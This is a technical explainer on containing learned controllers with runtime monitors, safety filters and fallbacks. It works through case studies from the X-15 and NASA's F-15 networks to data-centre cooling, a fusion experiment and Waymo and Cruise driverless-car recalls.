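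A plan for a car might end with the car stopped at the roadside, and a plan for a group of aircraft might end with each flying a separate circle. In one of Mehmood and colleagues' simulations, neural networks guided a group of F-16s across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks were used alone, but with the plan check, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

The stored plan is a list of commands computed in advance, so following it is open-loop control. In the basic version, the last command repeats forever. No such plan can keep the unstable example plant safe permanently if there is any disturbance, because even the smallest error grows without limit. Mehmood and colleagues suggest ending the plan in a region where a conventional feedback controller is known to be stable. This again requires some proof in advance, but only for a small region.

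### Changing the command without switching

A safety filter adjusts the network's command instead of replacing it. Suppose the example plant's deviation is 0.45 and the network commands 0.05. The next deviation would be 0.545, which is unrecoverable. A Simplex monitor would switch to the fallback controller, which would send −0.05. A filter would send 0.005, the largest command that keeps the next deviation within 0.5 (0.5 − 1.1 × 0.45 = 0.005).

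The plant is then exactly at 0.5, where only −0.05 will do and any disturbance is fatal. A more careful filter limits how fast the plant may use up its margin:

0.5 − |x(k+1)| ≥ (1 − γ) × (0.5 − |x(k)|)

γ lies between 0 and 1, and γ = 1 gives the filter just described. At γ = 0.2, the plant may use up at most a fifth of its remaining margin in one step, so at a deviation of 0.45 the filter sends −0.035. It also starts reducing a command of 0.05 at a deviation of about 0.17, compared with 0.41 for γ = 1.

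Most such filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive inside the recoverable set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a plant whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, the filter sends the command u that is closest to the network's proposal while satisfying:

∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero when h is zero and rises with h. At the edge of the recoverable set, where h is zero, h therefore cannot fall, so the plant cannot leave the set. Further inside, h may fall, and it may fall faster when it is larger. Because the condition is linear in u, a computer can quickly find the closest permitted command.

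For a vehicle at distance d from a wall, with speed v and maximum braking b, a suitable function is h = 2bd − v². It is positive whenever the vehicle can stop in time. With α(h) = ch, the condition limits the acceleration u to:

u ≤ ch/(2v) − b

Suppose b is 5 metres per second squared, c is 1 per second and the speed is 10 metres per second. At 20 metres from the wall, the vehicle may keep its speed but not accelerate. At 14 metres it has to brake at 3 metres per second squared, and at 10 metres at the full 5. A Simplex monitor would do nothing until close to 10 metres and then brake fully. Raising c to 2 per second also makes the filter act later, so that at 14 metres it requires braking at only 1 metre per second squared.

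Choosing h well is the hard part. If an engineer built the example plant's filter around the safe limit of 1 instead of the recoverable limit of 0.5, the first version of the filter would allow a command of 0.01 at a deviation of 0.9. That command would take the plant to 1, where staying within the limit requires a command of −0.1, twice what the actuator can deliver. The rate of change of h must also depend directly on the command. If h were the vehicle's distance from the wall, its rate of change would be −v, which does not contain u, so the condition could not restrict the command. Extended versions of the method handle this case.

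Predictive safety filters avoid the need for a formula for the whole recoverable set. At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of N commands, u_0 to u_(N−1), and the states x_1 to x_N that follow from them. With u_net as the network's proposal, it solves:

minimise |u_0 − u_net|², with x_(i+1) = F(x_i, u_i), every state within the safe set, every command within the actuator's limits, and x_N in a terminal set

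Here F is the plant model, and the terminal set is a small region where a known controller can keep the plant indefinitely. The filter sends only u_0 and repeats the search at the next step. Hobbs and colleagues describe a related method that simulates one fixed fallback controller instead of searching over all sequences, and uses the simulated path to determine which commands to allow.

In the example plant, the rule u = −0.6x stays within the command limits for deviations up to 0.08, so that range can serve as the terminal set. The strongest commands can bring the plant into this set within ten steps from a deviation of up to 0.34, and within thirty steps from up to 0.47. A longer plan therefore covers more of the recoverable set, but it takes more computation and relies more on the model. An error of 0.001 in the starting state grows to 0.017 over thirty steps.

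Hobbs and colleagues compared two switching designs and two barrier-function filters on a simple simulated vehicle approaching a wall. All four kept the vehicle within similar regions. The filters were slightly more cautious but intervened more smoothly. One of the filters needed no fallback controller, although Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping one in case the filter finds no permissible command.

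Such a filter works well at the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside users run their own code on small wheeled robots. The operators cannot check every program, so the filter prevents collisions whatever the code commands. A very simple model of the robots' motion is enough for this, so the recoverable set is easy to calculate.

ASTM F3269 is a civil aviation standard for designs of this kind and covers run time assurance in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues report that the first edition grew out of work on the Simplex architecture and that the second also allows filters. They see this as a near-term route to certifying aircraft with advanced controllers, because most of the evidence can be about the monitor and fallback controller instead of the network.

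### When the fallback is not enough

A monitor can detect a problem and still hand over to a fallback controller that cannot solve it. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated cars whose planner issued faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint, entering a forbidden area or taking so long that the journey could not finish within its budget. The main test used a rule-based planner rather than a neural network. Without any monitor, the cars completed 44 per cent of 108 journeys. With a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety, they also completed 44 per cent, because a car can skip a checkpoint without coming near a collision.

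Tsai and Hariri's own monitor, which also predicted whether the journey could still succeed, raised the figure to 73 per cent. In a smaller test of 36 journeys, with a trained network choosing the commands, the success rate rose from 28 to 75 per cent.

Tsai and Hariri then analysed 30 unsuccessful journeys. In all 30, the fallback controller had taken over but failed to recover. It could only follow the lane cautiously and slow down, so it could do little for a car in the wrong lane in heavy traffic. Traffic was dense in 21 of the 30, and 24 involved a failure of driving safety, not just an incomplete journey. They conclude that the main weakness was the fallback controller's limited ability to recover, not fault detection. That is plausible, but the monitor detected the problem late or not at all in nine of the 30. The fallback controller also took over about five times per journey on average,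 so the fact that it was active does not by itself explain a failure.

Late detection also caused more intervention. When the monitor looked only one step ahead, the fallback controller took over about 17 times per journey and 52 per cent of journeys succeeded. Looking four steps ahead cut takeovers to about 5 per journey and raised the success rate to 72 per cent.

Two fallback controllers can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace. If each danger has its own monitor and fallback controller, the system may avoid the ground first and enter the forbidden airspace while doing so. A single combined controller can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more to develop and verify.

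### What the protection costs

The most obvious drawback of a monitor is that it can be too cautious. The example plant is safe up to 1, but a monitor that allows for two worst-case commands takes control from the network at 0.33. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem with a mathematically proven monitor for a car following a series of waypoints. Small disturbances kept breaking the conditions of the proof, and each time the fallback controller slowed the car for little reason.

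One study in a racing simulator divided the situations of a car driven by a neural network into three zones. In the green zone, the car met the long-term conditions for reaching its next waypoint and passed a short-term collision check. In the yellow zone, it failed only the long-term conditions, so the network stayed in control while a program stored a recent safe state as a recovery target. The fallback controller steered towards that target only in the red zone, where the short-term check predicted a collision. This reduces unnecessary intervention but weakens the guarantee, since the short-term check looks only a limited time ahead.

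All these designs also depend on a model of the plant. If the example plant's true growth factor is 1.15 instead of 1.1, the fallback controller can hold deviations only up to 0.33, so it can't recover the plant if the monitor switches at 0.41. The monitor would have to switch at about 0.25 to allow for one worst-case command. A steady push of 0.01 per step would reduce the recoverable limit further, from 0.33 to 0.27. Engineers can design for a range of models and disturbances, but each addition to the range shrinks the trigger set and leaves the network less room to operate.

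Measurement errors have a similar effect. If a sensor may read 0.02 too low, the switch has to come 0.02 earlier. A sensor stuck at a normal value is worse, because the monitor never switches to the fallback controller, which would receive the same false reading anyway. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a separate check for missing signals and implausible values, which can stop the monitor from acting on bad data. But if that check disables the monitor while the network keeps running, the plant is unprotected.

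Many neural-network controllers are attractive because they can work from camera images, without a reliable measurement of the state. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers receive the full state, and note that reconstructing it from incomplete measurements is prone to error. If a monitor gets its state from a second network, that network's errors affect the monitor's decisions, and the safety proof no longer covers the part of the system most likely to fail.

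Finally, the extra components add expense and can fail or be attacked. Hobbs and colleagues advise against run time assurance if a simple controller can meet the requirements alone. Nesti and colleagues accept that a pendulum does not need a neural network, but chose the pendulum because it is a demanding test of timing. Where a network is needed, the fallback controller usually cannot do the same job. It can only bring the system to a safer state, such as stopping on the road, and this may create other dangers.

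## Containment in aircraft and industrial plant

Few learned controllers have flown aircraft or run industrial plant for long, and most of the evidence about them comes from the organisations that built or operated them. The longest-studied accident involved a self-adjusting controller that had no neural network.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. Its control surfaces had much less effect in thin air than in dense air, so no single gain suited a whole flight. The third X-15 therefore had a controller called the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains. The MH-96 also turned on small thrusters where the air was too thin for the control surfaces to work.

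Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct this aircraft's 65th flight, on 15 November 1967, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, an electrical arc in an experiment disturbed the aircraft's power supply for almost three minutes. The pilot, Michael Adams, reported two malfunction lights and then the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. Ground controllers kept telling him he was on course and looking good while the nose drifted to one side. Nearly four minutes after launch, he reported a spin.

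The aircraft came out of the spin in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began swinging the control surfaces between their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed it. The example plant also swings more and more widely if its gain is above 2.1.

The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain, but nothing disengaged it automatically. Adams was supposed to switch it off when he took manual control, and Barshi and colleagues find evidence that he forgot under a very heavy workload. They think switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation, and that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble. The warning lights worked, but neither the pilot nor ground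 control treated them as a reason to stop.

The self-adjusting controller was only one cause of the X-15 accident. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* names the electrical fault as the initiating event and the controller as a contributor. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) adds instrument failures that affected the pilot's decisions. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* focuses on how the controller and the aircraft's dynamics might have combined to cause the instability, and describes a self-adjusting controller that allows for the actuators' limits. Such a controller might have prevented the final oscillation, but it would not have corrected the pilot's instruments.

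According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), the accident was the only one in aerospace to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. However, few crewed vehicles have had such controllers. The aircraft had survived 64 earlier flights, but by the rule of three, that record was still consistent with a loss rate of almost 5 per cent per flight.

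### NASA's neural networks on an F-15

In early 2006, NASA began flying a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that learned in flight. The networks were meant to help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. A conventional controller calculated how to produce the rotation the pilot requested, and three networks added corrections in pitch, roll and yaw. Each network simply multiplied its inputs by adjustable weights and added up the results. A program adjusted the weights 80 times a second to reduce the remaining error.

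The networks ran on a single computer with no backup. The safety limits ran on the aircraft's four redundant flight computers, which could disconnect the networks and return to the conventional control laws. The design therefore resembled Simplex, with a person still flying the aircraft.

In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues worried most about a faulty command that drives a control surface hard in one direction and holds it there. Their first monitor set limits on the aircraft's state, including its speed, altitude, rotation and acceleration. In a simulated pitch-up failure, the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g (six times the force of gravity), but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll failure, the monitor never triggered, because the sideways acceleration stayed just inside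 its limit. The limits were too wide for the fallback controller to prevent the harm.

The engineers then added a "floating limiter", which checked the networks' commands before the aircraft had responded to them. It worked as follows:

1. The limiter placed a window around the network's current command. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the actuators allowed.
2. The window followed the command, but only slowly. A command that kept pushing in one direction soon reached the edge and could then move only as fast as the window.
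3. At the edge, the network stopped learning and a timer started. After a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the flight computers returned to the conventional control laws.
4. A command beyond a wider fixed range also disconnected the network.

The window moved very slowly while the aircraft was healthy because the network had little to correct. After a simulated failure, the window could move much faster because the network might need large commands to compensate. A window narrow enough for normal flight would have disconnected the network after a failure, when it was most useful.

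To test the limiter, Larson and colleagues simulated demanding manoeuvres repeatedly, inserting a faulty command half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. In one case, the aircraft peaked at about 2.5 g with the limiter and 11 g without it. Loads on the forward fuselage stayed well below 80 per cent of the design limit with the limiter and exceeded 200 per cent without it. The team generally did not fly a condition if its simulated loads exceeded 80 per cent of the design limit. In a few simulations of the most severe damage, the limiter disconnected the network almost immediately, but using recorded inputs from a human pilot solved this problem.

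All these failures were simulated. Bosworth, in *F-15 IFCS*, reports that the only safety disconnections in flight followed very aggressive pilot inputs, but does not say how many there were. The flights are therefore some evidence that the limiter did not interfere with the networks in ordinary manoeuvres, but the evidence that it would stop a dangerous command comes from the simulator.

#### What the networks achieved

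NASA simulated two kinds of damage in flight. The first made the aircraft less stable in pitch by changing how its canards, small wings near the nose, responded to the angle of the airflow. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured how much the pitch loop's gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable. Without the networks, it could fall by about 46 per cent when the simulated damage was mild but only 7 per cent when it was most severe. The networks improved these margins and made the aircraft respond more as intended, but their weights kept changing while the pilot manoeuvred.

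The second kind of damage was a jammed tail surface, which made the aircraft roll more than it pitched when the pilot pulled the stick back. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, reports tests in which two pilots flew in formation and rated the aircraft's handling from 1 (best) to 10. The networks generally improved the pitch response and, in one case, reduced the unwanted roll by about 30 per cent, but they also tended to cause a rolling oscillation between pilot and aircraft. One pilot rated side-to-side control a 7 in two of his three tests.

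Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation partly to a safeguard. The engineers had made the networks ignore errors below a threshold, to keep them from constantly adjusting to small errors. They set the threshold at 120 per cent of the errors seen in moderately aggressive manoeuvres on a healthy aircraft. The pitch network learned to respond to roll, which reduced one problem but made the roll response abnormal. A larger weight in the roll network could have corrected this, but the errors during the oscillation were below the threshold, so the weight did not change.

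In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues found that the choice of network inputs was another cause. One input was the conventional controller's own error correction, which closely tracked the error that drove the learning. A persistent error made that input's weight grow, which raised the gain of the whole loop. Signals between the networks and the flight computers took 50 to 63 milliseconds, so the pilot's commands always produced some error. The gain could rise until the aircraft oscillated, which caused more error and more learning.

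The team removed that input, lowered the learning thresholds, slowed learning during large manoeuvres and made unused weights shrink over time. In a test with the tail surface jammed, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without a network. The original networks did not reduce it, but the improved one halved it to 7. The average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without a network, 5 with the original and 3 with the improved one. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data. All these results come from NASA's own tests.

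The pilots were also adapting. On his first flight with the jammed surface and no network, one pilot rated precise control at 5. When he repeated the test later, he rated it at 3. If the network had been tested second, some of the pilot's own learning would have looked like an effect of the network.

### From ground-collision recovery to learned dogfighting

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 has a much longer operational record. The US Air Force began fitting it in autumn 2014. Its primary controller is a human pilot. The system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, Auto GCAS takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

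Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call. It recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, little more than three seconds from impact at the earlier rate of descent.

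Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, has credited it with saving more than ten pilots. That is persuasive evidence that a fallback manoeuvre can work in service, since an unconscious pilot has almost no other chance. But the count leaves out unnecessary activations and the crashes that the system failed to prevent. It is also weak evidence of how a learned controller would behave just inside the limits, where it might spend much more time than a pilot would.

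The Air Force has tested learned controllers on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. The controllers first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 one of them flew it against a crewed F-16 in a mock dogfight. The controller could command the aircraft's manoeuvres within flight-safety limits and rules for keeping aircraft apart. Two safety pilots could switch the controller off and fly the aircraft themselves.

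According to DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the programme, the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights. That pace would be hard to sustain if every new version needed its own proof of safety. DARPA also reported that the safety pilots never had to switch off the controller during the dogfights.

In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E fighter under the control of software from Helsing, with a safety pilot aboard, as on the X-62A flights. These flights show that learned controllers can fly demanding manoeuvres under a pilot's supervision, but not whether an automatic fallback could replace the pilot.

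### Cooling data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that a learned system had cut the energy used for cooling data centres by up to 40 per cent. At first the system only recommended settings, and human operators decided whether to use them. By 2018, it was controlling the cooling equipment directly, under the operators' supervision.

Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use, and a program chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met the safety constraints. DeepMind described several safeguards:

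- The system estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence.
- A program checked the chosen settings against limits from the data centre's operators. The local control system then checked them again against its own limits.
- If the learned system broke a constraint or lost contact with the plant, conventional rules could take over, with a gradual transition to avoid sudden changes.
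- Operators could override the system at any time, and they deliberately restricted it to a narrower range of conditions than the plant could handle.

The second check is the most useful of these if the network's confidence estimates are wrong, because it runs on the plant's controller and does not depend on the network's predictions. It cannot catch an inefficient command within the limits, but that would only waste energy. A wrong sensor reading could still cause both checks to give wrong results.

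Google reported savings in cooling energy of about 12 per cent when automatic control began and about 30 per cent after some nine months, as the system collected more data. If cooling used a tenth of a site's electricity, a 30 per cent saving would reduce the site's total by 3 per cent. These are the operator's own figures, and Google did not publish how often the conventional rules took over.

Later trials had more modest results. In 2022, DeepMind and Google, working with the building-equipment company Trane, reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent at two other facilities. In 2024, Meta reported that reinforcement learning had cut supply-fan energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent in a pilot. These figures are not directly comparable because the equipment and baselines differed.

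Xianyuan Zhan and colleagues published a more detailed test in 2025. Their controller learned from a production data centre's past records and then adjusted the centre's air-cooling units. In more than 2,000 hours of experiments, it saved 14 to 21 per cent of the cooling energy without breaking a safety or operating constraint. By the rule of three, 2,000 hours without a violation rule out only violations more frequent than about one every 670 hours. The system's developers were among the researchers, so the test was not independent.

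Cooling suits a learned controller unusually well because temperatures normally change slowly enough for a local controller to correct a poor setting, and conventional rules can do the whole job at a higher cost. An aircraft's fallback controller, by contrast, often has only seconds to act and may not be able to complete the flight.

### Ending a fusion experiment safely

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to confine a very hot gas, or plasma, for fusion research. The plasma can become unstable and collapse suddenly, which may damage a large machine. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network had directly controlled the magnetic coils of TCV, a Swiss tokamak, after a conventional controller had formed the plasma.

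Allen Wang and colleagues used a more cautious design in an experiment at TCV, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They wanted to shut down the plasma without triggering a collapse, which is difficult because the shutdown itself can cause instabilities. They built a model that combined physical equations with neural networks and trained it on 311 earlier experiments, only five of which had the high-performance plasma that most interested them. They then used reinforcement learning with this model to plan shutdowns that would stay away from known limits even if some of the model's assumptions were wrong.

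The learned part made its decisions before the experiment, and the machine's conventional controllers carried out the plan. Engineers could therefore inspect the whole plan beforehand, but the plan could not adapt to unexpected events. The planned shutdowns produced statistically significant improvements in several measures of stability. The researchers also predicted the outcome of an experiment with 20 per cent more plasma current before running it, which is a stricter test than fitting a model to past results. However, they ran and assessed the experiments themselves, and a plan that works on TCV may not suit a much larger tokamak.

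### Current requirements

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its second set of guidance on machine learning in 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them. In it, EASA asks developers to define the operating domain, manage the training data and show that the trained model performs as required. The guidance does not cover reinforcement learning or systems that keep learning in service, so it would not have been enough to approve the networks on NASA's F-15. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

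The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have drafted a joint process (ARP6983 in the United States, ED-324 in Europe) for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. It focuses on models whose training ends before they enter service. This makes the evidence easier to check, because engineers test the same model that flies.

For industrial plant, the National Academies distinguish general safety standards, such as the IEC 61508 series for programmable electronics, from those for a particular industry. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses how AI could fit into this framework. It divides AI into three groups: AI that engineers can assess under existing safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It also describes using conventional functions to keep equipment safe when AI controls it. As a technical report,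 it offers guidance but sets no requirements for plants.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems within its scope to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The solution may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require a fallback controller in every case or specify how quickly one must act.

The article also covers feedback loops, but it uses the term differently from control engineers. It means that a system that keeps learning in service may produce biased outputs that influence its later inputs. Developers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible. A controller with fixed weights could comply with this part of the article and still make its plant oscillate.

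These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The first group includes safety components in the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating, and in critical digital infrastructure. It might include a program that protects a data centre's equipment from overheating, but not one that only reduces the cooling bill.

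Article 15 does not apply directly to certified civil aircraft, but the European Commission must take the Act's standards for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain aviation rules. Military systems such as the X-62A would be exempt from the Act altogether, as would AI developed solely for scientific research.

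## Failure and fallback in driverless cars

Driverless taxis have a much larger public record of failures in service than learned controllers in aircraft or industrial plants. The largest US operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Nobody sits at the wheel, so any fallback has to come from the car's software, remote staff, or the company taking cars off the road.

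### The fast loop and the slow loop

The fast loop runs inside the car. Many times a second, the software locates nearby objects, predicts their movements, plans a path and commands the steering and brakes. The next measurements include the effects of those commands. Other software checks that the sensors and computers are working and that the car is still within its operating domain.

If the car cannot continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop at the roadside or in its lane. Waymo classes its system as Level 4, meaning it drives only in certain areas or conditions but must make a safe stop there without a driver taking over. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, gives this definition.

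Stopping takes time, and a stopped car is not always safe. At 29 metres per second (65 mph), a car that brakes gently at 3 metres per second squared needs almost ten seconds and 140 metres to stop. A driver approaching from behind at 29 metres per second needs about 114 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the first car has stopped in a freeway lane on a bend with 80 metres of visibility, that driver would hit it.

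A car can also request remote assistance when its software is uncertain what to do. A person elsewhere then provides information or advice, but the car still does the driving. An answer that takes ten seconds comes too late to prevent an imminent collision but may be soon enough for a car already waiting at an obstruction.

The slow loop passes through the company and its regulators:

1. Someone notices a failure, such as a company analyst, a passenger or a police officer.
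2. Engineers look for the cause.
3. The company changes the software or narrows the operating domain.
4. If the fault is a safety defect, the company files a recall with NHTSA. Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so a recall does not normally mean a trip to a garage.
5. The company or the regulator checks whether the failures have stopped.

The slow loop is needed even when the car's fast loop works exactly as designed, because the design may be wrong. Delay matters in the slow loop too, because the whole fleet keeps driving while engineers look for the cause of a failure.

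### School buses

US drivers generally have to stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the system sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus and moved the car.

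The cars had therefore detected the bus and responded correctly at first. Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the fault in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a correction that stopped the system from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles between the first known case and the end of the installation. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from the fault and no collisions. On 2 December, it decided to recall the 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction.

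Local records suggest that the August release was not the only cause. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) says that Atlanta's school district reported six cases dating back to May. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) says that the regulator had begun its own investigation because of television footage from Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it passed the bus.

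An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 showed that remote assistance can also fail. NTSB investigators found that an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

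November's correction could not have prevented this, because the false information came from the person who was supposed to help. The car was already in the right place, and waiting for the bus to leave would have had little downside. A safer design might require stronger evidence, such as a second person's answer, for leaving a safe stop than for staying there.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A complete correction should have left almost no incidents after that point, but the remedy may still have reduced their rate substantially. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and the query came about fifty weeks after the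 remedy. If incidents had continued at a constant rate, about 85 per cent of them would have come after the remedy, and "most" could mean a much smaller share.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, although a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it and acts on it. The regulator has not yet determined whether the later incidents came from the original fault, other software faults or wrong answers from remote assistance.

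### Floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek. Nobody was hurt.

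Slowing down helps with many uncertain hazards because it gives a driverless car's sensors more time. It helps less with water, whose depth may be no clearer up close. Glen Chou, a researcher at Georgia Tech, told WSB-TV in *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026) that driverless cars typically struggle to estimate the depth of a puddle. Once the water is deep enough to carry the car, braking and steering can't bring it back, so the last chance to stop is before the car enters the water.

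Waymo narrowed the operating domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. When it filed the recall in May, it was still developing a permanent remedy.

The interim restrictions were feedforward control, so they could not help with a flood nobody had predicted. In May, an empty Waymo car stopped in deep water in Atlanta before the National Weather Service issued any warning, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. A journalist riding in another car told WSB-TV that the car got through one pool of water and hit a second a few minutes later.

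Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. In November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The company paused service there, and the following week announced another pause in the Bay Area before forecast storms (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

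Parking the fleet reliably keeps it out of floods if the decision comes early enough. It also shifts some of the risk to human-driven cars, because people who still have to travel may use them in the same storm.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026, and each correction was insufficient. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first two rounds of incidents and corrections, and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes the later ones.

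| Dates in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries in Phoenix, past ramp-closure signs | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed lanes | Narrowed the operating domain to reduce encounters with closures |
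| 9 November | Three more entries | Stopped freeway rides and filed a new recall |

In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area entries, Waymo said the system may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. These two faults need different remedies, because better recognition does not help a car that has detected the cones but treats driving between them as the safer option.

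The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles and addressed both explanations. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down if they might already be inside one. It also made remote assistance better able to help after a car enters one. The last two changes are containment, since they limit the harm when the first two fail. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software four days later.

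California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Its reasons were that three cars had entered a construction zone on 5 November and that, the next day, a car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were controlling traffic. Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market but continued testing with trained specialists at the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

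Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the new recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo had no software remedy ready when it filed, so keeping the cars off freeways was the only protection.

A second recall filed that day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a less reliable source, adds that the car had stopped as instructed, then moved forward when passing traffic blocked its view of the officer. If so, the system had failed to retain an instruction that still applied, much as Bagnell's small aircraft lost track of a tree after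 dodging it. Waymo completed the correction on 6 November.

### When the fallback does the damage

The worst known failure of a minimal risk manoeuvre happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching about 7 mph. She was seriously injured.

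Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise's outside lawyers, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Moving out of traffic is often sensible after a minor side impact, so the fallback manoeuvre would have been reasonable if the software had identified the collision correctly. The sensor data did not correct the mistake in time. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the next month and changed the software so that a car would remain stationary after such a collision.

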